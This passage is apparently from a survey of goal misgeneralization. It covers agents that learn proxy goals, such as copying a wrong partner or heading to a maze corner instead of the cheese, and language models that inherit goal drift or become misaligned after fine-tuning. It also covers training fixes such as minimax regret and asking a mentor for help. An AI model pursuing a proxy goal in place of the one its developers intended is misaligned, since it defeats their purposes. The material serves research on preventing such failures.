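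Shah and colleagues tested the agent alongside an "anti-expert", a bot that always headed for a wrong sphere. The agent followed the bot and scored far worse than a random policy. Ten visits in the wrong order would earn 1 point and then lose 9, for a total of −8, and an agent that followed faster would lose points faster.

The agent's inputs included its most recent reward, so it could observe these penalties and could in principle have used them to work out that its partner was wrong. But the experts in training had been nearly perfect, so a penalty there would usually have meant that the agent itself had made a mistake. Training therefore gave it little reason to learn that a penalty could mean its partner was wrong.

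It is less clear whether the agent could have found the right order alone. In a simpler training run on small, flat worlds, an agent eventually learned to find the order by trial and error. Bhoopchand and colleagues trained the final agent with an automatic curriculum that made tasks harder when the agent was benefiting enough from the bot and easier when it was not. This kept the bot useful throughout training, and in one example they give, the finished agent could not solve the task without it. It is unknown whether a little more training would have changed that. Even so, the agent could have avoided most of its losses by standing still.

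Besides the reward, training used an auxiliary loss, an additional penalty that shapes what the network learns. This loss trained the agent's memory to predict the bot's position, and agents trained without it failed to learn from the bot at all. It did not reward following the bot, but it made the bot's position readily available to the policy and may have contributed to the agent's reliance on the bot.

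Some evidence suggests that this kind of reliance can arise without such a loss. In *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024) trained agents beside demonstrators of varying accuracy, using only the agents' own rewards. On a task that required learning a sequence of digits, agents trained with very accurate demonstrators later did worse than those trained with somewhat unreliable ones. Cook and colleagues attribute this to over-reliance on the demonstrator, though they did not test the agents with a deliberately misleading one.

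### Why an accidental case counts for more

Monster Gridworld needed a lot of adjustment before it showed the failure clearly. Tree Gridworld began as a continual-learning version of the same game, and Shah and colleagues removed the shields when the agent failed to learn to collect them.

The sphere-following agent is stronger evidence because it needed no such adjustment. Its developers chose the world, rewards and training method to produce a useful agent, and one of them, Edward Hughes, brought the failure to Shah and colleagues' attention. The case shows that goal misgeneralization can arise in a fairly complex system without anyone trying to produce it. It does not show how often this happens, because nobody counted the other agents that might have failed in a similar way but did not. It is also unsurprising that the agent learned to imitate, since the developers wanted it to, even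 though they did not reward imitation directly.

More recent language models can also pick up bad behavior from a predecessor. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, used the same stock-trading simulation and told models to maximize profit. When the newer models worked from the start, they kept to that goal almost perfectly despite pressure to do otherwise. But when they took over after 30 steps from GPT-4o-mini, an older model that had drifted from the goal, several continued its drift. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the stated goal. These models were given the correct goal in their instructions, whereas the sphere-following agent had to infer the right order from its partner or its rewards.

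### Who caused the change, and what training had shown

| Case | What changed | Who caused it | What training had shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monster Gridworld | The monsters disappeared | The agent destroyed them, after researchers lengthened the episode | Apples earned reward and shields did not, but there were almost always monsters |
| Tree Gridworld | Trees became scarce | The agent | Before the first peak, very little about scarcity |
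| Sphere-following agent | The partner went the wrong way | Researchers replaced the partner | Wrong spheres brought penalties, but the partner was almost always right |

A person reading the reward record in Monster Gridworld would have learned which objects were valuable, but a policy trained on those rewards does not necessarily learn this. Training adjusts the policy's actions in the situations it encounters, and collecting shields was a good action in nearly all of them. The 25-step agents had the information needed to tell apples from shields, but hardly any practice acting on it when there were no monsters.

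The sphere-following agent received more direct information during the test: a penalty at each wrong sphere. The penalties did not change its behavior, because its weights were fixed by then and it had not learned to stop following its partner when penalized. Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest training such an agent with a mixture of partners, including some that are unreliable or have different objectives, so that it must also learn whom to copy.

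## Why identical training can produce different proxy goals

The maze agent that chose a yellow gem over a red line would have earned the same reward in training whether it had learned to pursue yellow objects, lines, or anything that stood out from the background. Which of these goals an agent learns depends partly on how easy each one is to learn and partly on chance.

### Which proxies are easier to learn

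Langosco and colleagues suggest that a proxy may be easier to learn because its features are simpler, because it receives more frequent feedback, or because it relies on features that the network tends to pick up.

In the coin game, running right seems simpler than pursuing the coin because a network can output much the same move on every screen, without having to find a small object and adjust its moves to the object's position. But a goal that is simple to describe in English may not be simple for a network. Researchers rarely measure simplicity before training, so they may be tempted to conclude that whichever goal an agent learned must have been the simpler one.

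Brown and Young measured which features their network tended to pick up. An agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but one trained on red diamonds preferred red objects to diamonds. They fitted a model that gives each feature a strength, roughly how readily an agent comes to value it. Crosses had a strength of 8.9, red 4.5 and diamonds 3.5, which puts red between the two shapes. Black, which was also the color of the maze walls, had a strength of only 1.6.

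To check that these numbers did more than summarize the choices they came from, Brown and Young fitted the model to agents trained on a single goal, then used it to predict the choices of agents trained on two goals in sequence. The model's error was about half that of a uniform guess, so the network's tendencies are regular enough to predict, at least in these mazes.

Only chests earned reward, so it is less obvious how keys could give more frequent feedback than chests. The critic could provide that feedback. Once it has learned that an agent with a key usually opens a chest, its estimate rises as soon as the agent picks up a key. If the estimate rises from 4 to 9, δ is 0.999 × 9 − 4, or about 5, and training reinforces the pickup before any chest opens. This mechanism is plausible, but nobody has shown that it produced the key collector.

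### A thousand agents in a smaller maze

Ramanauskas and Şimşek investigated whether the same training would produce the same proxy every time in the yellow-line experiment. They trained more than 1,000 agents and tested them in over 10 million episodes.

The researchers began with the original code, in which shrinking the image could make an object vanish. The game reduces each maze from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64, which leaves each cell of the largest mazes only two or three pixels wide. In a sample of 100 levels, the line vanished from the shrunken image in about half, but the gem vanished in only about 20 percent.

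For a rough estimate of this effect, suppose that the two objects vanish independently, and that an agent with no preference goes to whichever object it can see, choosing evenly if it can see both or neither. Only the gem would be visible in 40 percent of levels, and only the line in 10 percent. The agent would reach the gem first in 65 percent of levels, which is the 40 percent plus half of the remaining 50 percent. The original figure was 89 percent, so the vanishing lines probably exaggerated the preference for the gem but did not create it.

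Ramanauskas and Şimşek then built a simpler maze that was always five cells by five, so both objects stayed visible. It had no dead ends, so an agent never had to cross one object to reach the other. They redrew the objects in pure colors, because the original yellow gem and yellow line had been slightly different shades and the red line had contained a few yellow pixels. Touching either object ended the episode. Training an agent now took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours.

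The first agent they trained chose the yellow gem over the red line, as in the original experiment. They then trained 100 agents on the yellow line, changing only the random seed, which set both the initial weights and the training levels. They tested every agent on the same 1,000 new levels. A trained agent typically reached an object in 4 steps, while a random agent needed 96. Most of the 100 strongly preferred the gem, but several equally capable agents had no preference.

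The agents disagreed much more when the researchers replaced the red line with a green one. Many now preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem.

### Yellow is red plus green

The explanation that Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose depends on how the network receives color. An image arrives as three grids of numbers, called channels, which give the amount of red, green and blue at each point. Pure yellow has the maximum value in the red and green channels and zero in the blue. On a black background, which is zero in all three, the objects appear as follows:

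| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (the training goal) | Line | Line | Nothing |
| Yellow gem | Gem | Gem | Nothing |
| Red line | Line | Nothing | Nothing |
| Green line | Nothing | Line | Nothing |

Suppose an agent has learned to find its goal through the green channel alone. Given a green line and a yellow gem, it detects both, but the line looks exactly like the training goal in that channel. The agent goes to the line, so it appears to prefer shape to color. Given a red line and a yellow gem, it detects only the gem and goes to it, so it now appears to prefer color to shape.

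An agent that relied on the red channel would make the opposite choice in both tests. The two agents would be indistinguishable in training because the yellow line appears identically in both channels.

This account doesn't immediately explain why the red line did so much worse than the green one. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected the background textures, whose colors are unevenly spread across the channels. They trained another 100 agents on plain black backgrounds, and the red and green results became much more similar.

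They also tested the account by giving these agents a choice between a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference, which suggests that they used both channels. If the account is right, agents that favor the green line should also favor the yellow gem over the red line, since they would have trouble detecting a red line. A regression between the two preferences gave an R² of 0.56, meaning that one accounts for 56 percent of the variation in the other. Ramanauskas and Şimşek considered this relationship reasonably strong but weaker than they had expected.

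Some of the remaining variation comes from agents that do not fit the account. One preferred the green line to the red line, and the red line to the yellow gem. An agent that relied only on the green channel would have ranked the red line last, so this agent may also have learned something about shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents on a red line against a black background, so the goal appeared in only one color channel. They expected no misgeneralization because these agents had no choice of channel. But when choosing between a yellow line and a red gem, the agents again split roughly evenly. The researchers could not explain this, though the green component of the yellow line may have led some agents to avoid it. In a related test, agents trained on red lines seemed to avoid green and blue ones, and the researchers suggest that the agents may have perceived those lines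 as walls.

As originally observed, agents trained on a yellow line tend to choose a yellow gem over a red line. However, they cannot be said to prefer color to shape in general, because their choice depends on the color of the line in the test. Many of them are better described as pursuing whatever shows up in the green channel, which is not a goal that a person would think to test for. Ramanauskas and Şimşek acknowledge that their maze may be too simple for an agent to learn general ideas of color and shape, and they expect more complex agents to have real preferences between the two.

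### Rare agents

Ramanauskas and Şimşek also looked for outliers among 512 agents trained on a white line, which appears in all three color channels and so allows more ways to learn the task. They tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects, with 1,000 levels per pair.

Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. An agent that relied on the blue channel would behave this way, because a yellow line does not appear in that channel. Another agent took longer than a random agent to finish when the lines were pure red, green or blue. Two seemed to ignore the blue channel, and one was highly capable in every test and showed no color preference.

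Among 512 agents compared on this many measures, some will have extreme values, and a few of those values will be flukes. One agent seemed to have circular preferences, but its choices were so close to even that the researchers dismissed this as a statistical artifact. The agent that chose the white gem is harder to dismiss, because a strong preference over 1,000 levels is not sampling noise. If such an agent appears once in 512 runs, a researcher who trained ten agents would have a 98 percent chance of seeing none, and one who trained 100 would have an 82 percent chance.

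### Equal scores, different rules

D'Amour and colleagues found that random seeds can have large effects outside reinforcement learning. They trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier from different seeds. Accuracy on ordinary photographs averaged 75.9 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions, the standard deviation was 2.4 points.

A language model provides a clearer example of competing rules. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, 100 times (that is, trained it further on a narrower task) to decide whether one sentence implies another. The runs all started from the same pretrained model and differed only in the order of the examples and the initial weights of a small added classifier.

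In the training data, a sentence often implies another that reuses its words, so answering "yes" when two sentences share words is a useful shortcut. All 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent on ordinary test examples. The researchers then tested them on pairs in which the subject and object were swapped. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor." Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0 to 66 percent and averaged 19 percent. Since guessing would score 50 percent, the lowest-scoring models must have been applying the shortcut consistently. Even the best model was only modestly better than guessing, so no seed produced a model that had properly learned the intended rule.

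McCoy and colleagues suggest that training has many equally good stopping points, and that small random differences decide which one a run reaches. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports later evidence for this. The models that relied on shared words and those that made some use of syntax lay in separate basins, which are regions of low training error with higher error between them. A run in one basin is unlikely to cross to the other.

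Some measured differences between runs, however, come from the choice of test examples. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs for each of two sizes of BERT. For the smaller model, test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but the estimated standard deviation of true performance was only 0.21 points, so most of the variation came from the particular examples in the test set. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of the variation was real. In the maze study, each agent was tested on 1,000 levels, so its measured preference has a standard error of at most 1.6 points, far too small to explain why some agents chose the line and others the gem.

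### Differences that begin in pretraining

McCoy and colleagues guessed that their models might have varied even more if they had repeated the pretraining too. D'Amour and colleagues did repeat it, pretraining a larger BERT from five seeds and fine-tuning each version 20 times. In one test, they measured how closely a model's judgments of sentence similarity reflected the actual share of women in various professions. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the 100 models, which had nearly equal scores on the task itself. Both the pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed affected the correlation.

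Yang and Park (2026) provide the most detailed recent evidence in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*. They pretrained 278 small language models, varying only the seed, on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. They then fine-tuned each model to calculate the angle between two lines joining pairs of cities. In the fine-tuning examples, all four cities lay in the Americas or all four lay elsewhere, while the test mixed the two groups.

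The models' final pretraining losses were within 5 percent of one another, but their accuracy on the mixed test ranged from 7 to 50 percent. The fine-tuning seed generally mattered much less. Selecting models for low pretraining loss would not have helped, because only 2 of the 27 with the lowest loss were among the 15 that generalized well.

Yang and Park traced the difference to how the models represented the cities internally. When they trained two poor models to match a good model's internal representations, accuracy on the mixed test rose to about 28 percent. Training them to match the good model's outputs left accuracy very low. So two models can give nearly the same answers before fine-tuning yet learn different things from it. Yang and Park measured whether a skill generalizes, not which goal a model pursues, but the same internal differences could plausibly affect both.

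Earlier training can also outweigh later training data. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky studied 32 cognitive biases in two language models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, including the framing effect, in which irrelevant wording changes a decision. They fine-tuned each model on its own instruction data and on the other's, using three random seeds for each combination. Patterns of bias were more similar between models that shared pretraining than between models that shared fine-tuning data. Results varied moderately between seeds, and some biases were near zero with one seed and much stronger with another.

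The groups were only weakly separated, and the two models differ in architecture as well as pretraining data, so the study doesn't show which part of the pretrained model is responsible. But Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in versions of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B that other developers had fine-tuned. Brown and Young's maze agents behaved similarly, keeping some preference for features of their first goal after training on a second.

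Other recent studies found less variation. *PolyPythias* (2025) compares ten pretraining seeds at each of five model sizes and concludes that language modeling is largely stable. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found that the word predictions of larger models grew more alike again late in training, while those of smaller models never did. This suggests that scale may reduce the variation. But McCoy and colleagues' models also agreed on ordinary text, and they still disagreed elsewhere.

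Two fine-tuning studies are more relevant because they looked at unwanted behavior. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), fine-tuning made the models more harmful with every seed, and in the most variable case the harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) examines models that give harmful answers on many subjects after fine-tuning on narrow data, such as risky financial advice. Changing the learning schedule did not meaningfully change their behavior. The runs behaved similarly even though the narrow data did not specify how to answer questions on other subjects. Underspecification therefore allows variation but doesn't guarantee it, because starting from the same pretrained model may lead every run toward the same solution.

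### What a single run can show

One trained agent is enough to prove that a training setup can produce a particular proxy goal, and that a correct reward does not guarantee the intended one. It gives only a rough idea of how often that proxy goal appears. If an outcome occurred in fewer than one run in twenty, a researcher who trained a single agent would have less than a 5 percent chance of seeing it. So an outcome that appears in the only run is probably not that rare, provided the researcher did not pick the run for its result, but it could still be anywhere from uncommon to nearly certain.

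A claim about an architecture or training method needs evidence from several training runs, so D'Amour and colleagues say that results from tests like theirs apply to individual trained models.

Agreement between runs on a single test can be misleading. In both yellow-line studies, agents with different seeds mostly chose the gem over the red line. Testing with a green line showed that agents making the same choice had learned different ways of finding the goal.

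## How varied training changes the rate of failure

Inductive bias and chance determine which goal an agent learns only because its training levels are consistent with more than one goal. Designers can reduce this ambiguity by including distinguishing levels, in which an agent that pursues the proxy goal earns less reward than one that pursues the intended goal. In several experiments with ordinary training, the failure was prevented when distinguishing levels made up 1 or 2 percent of the training levels in some games and about 10 percent in others. A training method that seeks out the levels where the agent performs worst can prevent the failure with far fewer distinguishing levels.

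### Variety that builds skill and variety that separates goals

The coin agent's 100,000 training levels were varied enough to make it skilful in new ones, but pursuing the coin never earned more reward than running right in any of them. Langosco and colleagues conclude that preventing the failure takes "diversity of a different sort".

"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" reports on a series of agents trained with the coin at a random place in some of the levels. When just 2 percent of the levels (2,000 of 100,000) had a randomly placed coin, the agents missed the coin much less often in the test, and higher percentages helped more. Agents in the monster game that trained on 100-step episodes benefited from the same kind of variety, because they spent some of their training on boards without monsters.

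The failure was harder to remove in mazes. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the top right corner and varied the region's size from 1 to 16. As the region grew, agents got better at finding cheese anywhere in the maze, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. The researchers were somewhat surprised that agents still headed for the corner when doing so no longer perfectly matched the cheese's location in training.

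The contrast may arise because the two sweeps varied different things. Exceptions were rare in the coin game, but the coin could be far from the end of the level, and an agent that ran past it got no reward. In the maze, exceptions became common as soon as the region grew, but the cheese stayed in the same part of the maze, so an agent could head for the corner and look for the cheese once it was nearby. With a discount factor of 0.999, even a 50-step detour would reduce its reward by only about 5 percent. How strongly training discourages a proxy goal therefore depends on how much reward the agent loses in the exceptional levels as well as on how many there are.

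### Regret, and how much of it training tolerates

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues made this reasoning precise. Their central measure is expected regret, which is how far a policy's expected return V(π; θ), its average discounted reward in level θ, falls short of the best possible there:

Regret(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

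Suppose a mouse can reach a piece of cheese in 20 steps and γ is 0.999. The best possible return is 0.999¹⁹, or about 0.98. A mouse that takes 40 steps gets about 0.96, so its regret is 0.02. A mouse that goes to an empty corner and stays there gets nothing, so its regret is 0.98. If walls enclose the cheese, every policy gets nothing and has zero regret.

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a policy to maximize average return over a fixed mixture of levels, but training usually stops slightly short of the maximum. Let returns lie between 0 and 1, and let ε be the largest shortfall allowed in training. As before, α and β are the proportions of C-distinguishing levels in training and after deployment. By the first theorem, if α ≤ ε, then at least one policy within ε of the maximum average return in training pursues the proxy goal perfectly after deployment and falls more than βC short of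 the best possible return there.

For example, suppose that 1 percent of training levels are distinguishing, the best possible return in every level is 1, and an agent passes training if its average return is within 2 percent of the best possible. An agent that pursues only the proxy goal gets 1 in 99 percent of the levels and, at worst, 0 in the others. Its average return is at least 0.99, so it passes. If 90 percent of levels are distinguishing after deployment and C is 0.5, the same agent's average return could be more than 0.45 below the maximum.

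The theorem shows that such an agent would pass, but whether training would produce one still depends on inductive bias, which the theorem does not model. An agent pursuing the proxy goal can also pass when α is greater than ε. If 5 percent of levels are distinguishing but the agent's shortfall in each is only 0.2, the average shortfall is again 0.01, and the agent passes. The maze agent whose cheese was never far from the corner was in roughly this situation.

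### Training against the worst case

The second theorem concerns a different objective, minimax expected regret. For each policy, an adversary chooses the mixture of levels that gives the highest expected regret, and the aim of training is to find the policy for which this highest regret is lowest. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that any policy within ε of this minimum also achieves a return within ε of the best possible after deployment, on any mixture of levels the adversary could have chosen.

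A policy that plays every level perfectly has zero regret on each one, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε on every mixture of levels, including the one it meets after deployment. The corner-seeking mouse has a regret of 0.98 in a single level, so it doesn't meet this condition when ε is 0.02, however rare that level is in ordinary training.

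The guarantee requires the policy to observe which level it is in. If a mouse can't tell whether the cheese is behind the left or right door, no policy can avoid regret in both cases, and the guarantee can weaken. It also weakens if the adversary finds only nearly the worst levels, though only by as much as the adversary falls short. The theorem follows almost directly from the definition of good worst-case performance. It assumes that the hard part, finding the worst levels and training a policy to do well in them, has been done.

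### How many exceptions ordinary training needs

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared the two objectives in their three maze games. During training, the cheese is usually in the top left corner in the corner game and on a dish in the dish game, while levels in keys and chests usually have 3 keys and 10 chests rather than 10 keys and 3 chests. The researchers trained agents with 0.001 to 10 percent distinguishing levels, and with 0 and 100 percent for comparison, then tested them on distinguishing levels.

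With ordinary training, goal misgeneralization continued until distinguishing levels made up around 10 percent of training in the corner game and in keys and chests. In the dish game, about 1 percent was enough to stop it. These thresholds are rough, but they show that the 2 percent threshold from CoinRun is not a general rule. Langosco and colleagues tested no proportions between 0 and 2 percent, so CoinRun's own threshold may be lower.

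In the two cheese games, agents trained for 200 million steps, with a fresh batch of levels every 128 steps, so each agent saw about 1.6 million levels. When 1 percent of levels had the cheese outside the corner, an agent in the corner game trained on about 16,000 such levels and still learned to go to the corner. At 0.001 percent, it would have trained on about 16 such levels.

Longer training helped a little. In the dish game with 0.1 percent distinguishing levels, agents gradually stopped misgeneralizing when training continued past 200 million steps. This fits the first theorem, since more training should reduce the shortfall a policy can still have. At lower proportions, even 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training did not match what most of the adversarial methods achieved in 200 million.

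### How an adversary multiplies rare levels

In ordinary training, a rare level stays rare no matter how badly the agent does in it. The adversarial methods add a program that estimates the agent's regret in each level and makes the agent train more on levels with high regret.

The simpler of the two methods, prioritized level replay, stores 4,096 levels. In some rounds it generates a new batch, estimates the agent's regret in each level, and stores the levels with the highest regret. In other rounds the agent trains on stored levels. Suppose an agent always goes to the corner and 1 percent of new levels have the cheese elsewhere. A batch of 256 would contain two or three of these levels, each with regret near 1, while most of the others would have regret near 0. If the program stored all the high-regret levels, they would fill its memory after about 1,600 batches, and the agent would be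 training almost entirely on levels that make up 1 percent of the original mixture. As the agent learned to fetch the cheese, its regret in these levels would fall and other levels would replace them.

The other method, ACCEL, also makes altered copies of the levels the agent trains on, for example by adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting position. It stores the copies with high regret, so a single rare level can produce many more. In the main experiments, these edits could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

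Both methods made distinguishing levels more common in nearly every case. In the corner game, all the adversarial agents generalized correctly when 1 percent of the original levels were distinguishing, while ordinary training needed 10 percent. When ACCEL could calculate regret using the exact best possible return, it did well in all three games at every proportion above zero, down to 0.001 percent. Each run took roughly double the computing time.

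To find where these agents failed, the researchers took one maze from the corner game and moved the cheese through 122 positions. The better methods produced agents that could find it in more positions, but some agents still missed it in certain places. In another test, the cheese in the exceptional levels was always within a square around the corner. Ordinary training did badly whatever the size of the square, while the adversarial methods sometimes produced agents that could find cheese anywhere.

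Both methods failed when the original mixture contained no distinguishing levels, because they had none to multiply. The exception was a version of ACCEL that prevented the failure because its designers had allowed its edits to move the cheese, which could create distinguishing levels. But designers who use such a tool don't need to know in advance that they should vary the cheese's position, which is an advantage when nobody has thought of the proxy goal.

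### When the estimate of regret is wrong

Calculating regret exactly requires knowing the best possible return. A program can work this out for a small maze, but not for most tasks. The study's practical alternative was to subtract the agent's current average return in a level from the highest return it had achieved there. In keys and chests, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary training.

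Suppose a level has 10 keys and 3 chests, and the agent spends so long gathering keys that it has never opened more than one chest. If it opens one every time, its estimated regret is zero, although a good agent would open two more. In an ordinary level, the agent sometimes opens two chests and sometimes three, so its estimated regret is about 0.5. The program would choose the ordinary level for further training and discard the one that could have corrected the agent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that high returns rarely occur by chance in the distinguishing levels because chests are scarce there.

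Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, also found that current estimates of regret miss challenging levels and that larger environments make the problem worse. They propose a new estimate that did better in their experiments. They aimed to improve performance in unfamiliar environments generally, so it is not yet known whether their method would stop an agent from hoarding keys.

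Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried training on the levels where the agent's return was lowest, which requires no estimate of the best possible return. The agents did badly even in ordinary levels. In the corner game, the mouse could not reach the cheese in about 80 percent of the stored levels, compared with about 18 percent of newly generated levels with the cheese in the corner. An impossible level always has a low return but no regret, so the regret-based methods quickly discarded such levels.

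A more basic assumption is that the reward is correct in the distinguishing levels. That is easy to ensure when the reward is for touching cheese, but in a complicated task, designers are least likely to have checked the reward in rare situations. Suppose the tomato robot's reward comes from a color sensor that mistakes green fruit for ripe fruit in a greenhouse with violet lamps. A robot that correctly left the green fruit alone would appear to have high regret there, so the program would send it back repeatedly until it learned to pick green tomatoes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that future methods could treat the goal as uncertain in rare levels.

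### From the corner to the cheese

An agent can spend part of its training pursuing the proxy goal even when distinguishing levels are common. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, studied this in a simplified corner game on an 11-by-11 board without internal walls. In one set of runs, 60 percent of the levels had cheese at a random position and the rest had it in the top left corner.

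The agents quickly learned to move up or left at random, regardless of where the cheese was. After a long time, they typically switched to taking a shortest path to the corner, through the cheese if possible. After another long period, they began going directly to the cheese wherever it was. Regret fell sharply at each switch and changed little in between.

Elliott and colleagues explain this order as a trade-off between regret and complexity. They measure complexity with the local learning coefficient, which describes how precisely the network's weights must be set to produce a policy. Some nearby settings of the weights have regret within a small tolerance of the policy's own, and the coefficient measures how fast this set of settings shrinks as the tolerance gets smaller. If halving the tolerance leaves about a quarter of the set, the coefficient is 2, and if it leaves about a thousandth,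 the coefficient is 10. A policy with a low coefficient is simple in the sense that many nearby settings do almost equally well. Across 25 runs, the estimates averaged 28 for moving up or left, 126 for heading to the corner and 329 for going to the cheese.

The theory behind the measure describes an idealized learner that updates its beliefs about which weights are best after every episode. After n episodes, it favors the policy with the lowest value of

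n × regret + λ log n

where λ is the coefficient. Early on, a simple policy can win despite its higher regret. The regret term grows faster, however, so a better but more complex policy eventually overtakes it. The coefficients for the corner and the cheese differ by about 203. If going to the corner had 0.1 more regret, the idealized learner would switch to the cheese after about 20,000 episodes. If the difference in regret were 0.01, it would take about 250,000.

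This suggests why rare distinguishing levels are so ineffective. The rarer they are, the less regret the proxy goal produces on average, and the longer the simpler policy persists. The calculation is only illustrative, because nobody has yet worked out exactly how the idealized learner relates to real training, which adjusts the weights in small steps. However, Elliott and colleagues confirmed the qualitative prediction that complexity rises when regret suddenly falls.

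The agents skipped the corner stage when the discount factor was 0.99 and the cheese was at a random position in 60 or 70 percent of levels. They switched directly from moving up or left to pursuing the cheese. The discount factor matters because it determines how much reward an agent loses by taking a longer route.

Elliott and colleagues note that if training had stopped during the corner stage, the agent would have had the wrong goal. As with the tree-chopping agent at its first peak, one could equally say that it had not finished learning, since it was still losing reward in many training levels. In practice, designers might mistake a long plateau for the end of training.

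The order in which an agent encounters different goals can also matter. Brown and Young trained agents on one object and then on another that shared its color or shape. The agents came to value the shared feature more, and valued the new feature much less than they did when the two objects had nothing in common. For example, an agent trained on red circles and then on red crosses would tend to value redness at the expense of the cross shape. Adding variety late in training may therefore be less effective than including it from the start, though Brown and Young did not test this in levels where two goals no longer coincided.

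### When training never separates the goals

Sometimes designers have no training levels in which the goals differ, perhaps because they can't simulate such situations. They might hope to make up for this with a better reward.

Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, tested feedback from a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, on an agent trained in mazes with the cheese near the top right corner. They gave the model records of the agent's behavior and asked how the training might go wrong. In 80 percent of queries, its answers included the problem that the cheese could not be distinguished from its location. They then ran the agent in mazes with the cheese anywhere, had GPT-4 compare pairs of its attempts, and built a reward model from these comparisons. The reward model supplied the reward for the last third of the agent's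 training, in the original mazes.

The new reward improved the agent's test score for seven of the ten region sizes, with the greatest improvement at size 4. There was no improvement at size 1, and even a reward model that perfectly distinguished going to the cheese from going to the corner could not have produced one, because the cheese was in the corner of every training maze. The results at larger sizes were uneven, with an improvement at 9 but not at 8 or 10, so the precise pattern may not mean much.

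Another approach is to let the agent ask for help after deployment. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) proves that an agent with access to a mentor, even an imperfect one, can earn high reward where some mistakes are permanent. But the guarantee weakens very quickly as the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation grows. It also applies to learning algorithms designed to ask for help, whereas the coin agent already has a fixed policy and nothing to indicate that the policy is wrong.

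Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether such an agent could ask for help at the right moments. They put a coin agent trained in the usual way in 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins. Whenever the coin agent asked for help, a mentor agent trained on levels of that kind chose its next move. In one version, the coin agent asked when the probability of its most likely move was unusually low compared with training. Other versions used related measures of uncertainty.

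Asking for help always improved the results, but the agent rarely asked when it came to a coin in the middle of a level. It asked most often at the right-hand wall, after it had already passed the coin. Trinh and colleagues also tried a program that detects unusual observations. This did better, especially when it used the coin agent's internal features, the numbers its network computes just before choosing a move.

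However, asking at random was significantly better than asking when uncertain, and about as good as using the detector. Any policy that hands some moves to a competent mentor should get more coins, so random asking is the right baseline. By that standard, none of the methods had learned when help was needed. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) later compared 23 methods for deciding when to hand over control, in 19 environments. No method was consistently best, and their results still fell well short of the best possible.

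To find out what the coin agent was missing, Trinh and colleagues trained two programs to decide when the agent should ask for help, using levels with randomly placed coins. Both did far better than any of the other methods. The program that received the screen image requested help 11.4 percent of the time when a coin was present and never when it was absent. The other program received only the agent's internal features, and it requested help more often without a coin (13.4 percent of the time) than with one (6.1 percent). It seemed to have learned to ask near ledges, where the coin often was.

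Trinh and colleagues suggest that the coin agent's features did not represent the coin at all. The evidence is indirect, since the program might have failed to use information that was there, but the explanation is plausible. The coin never affected which move was best during the agent's training, so training did little to make the network represent it. An agent whose features omit the coin can't become uncertain about it. The program that used the screen image avoided this problem, but only because it had trained on levels where the coin was not at the end, and the designers were supposed to lack such levels.

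## Whether the trained agents have goals or contextual heuristics

An agent that reaches the corner of every maze may represent the corner and work out a route to it. It may instead have several goals and act on different ones in different circumstances. Or it may have only contextual heuristics, which are learned rules that apply in particular circumstances, such as "at a fork, take the branch that leads up or right". These rules need not serve one overall goal.

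These possibilities predict different behavior in new situations. Suppose a mouse learned to find cheese near the top right corner, and researchers then put cheese elsewhere. If the mouse has the single goal of reaching the corner, it should walk past the cheese however close it is. If it has two goals, it might go for nearby cheese but head for the corner when the cheese is far away. The simple rule about forks can't explain Langosco and colleagues' agents, which also completed routes that first led down or left. A larger set of rules might explain them, and an agent following those rules should get through most mazes but fail in unusual ones.

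### Why training might produce heuristics

Alex Turner gave a reason to expect heuristics in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. Reinforcement learning strengthens the computations that led to reward. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts trash in a bin. While the robot works, its network computes where the trash is and how to grip it, so the reward strengthens those computations. It would strengthen a computation about getting the button pressed only if the network already contained one and acted on it. Turner therefore expected the robot to learn to deal with trash, not to seek reward. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" only if it reliably chooses getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting the reward.

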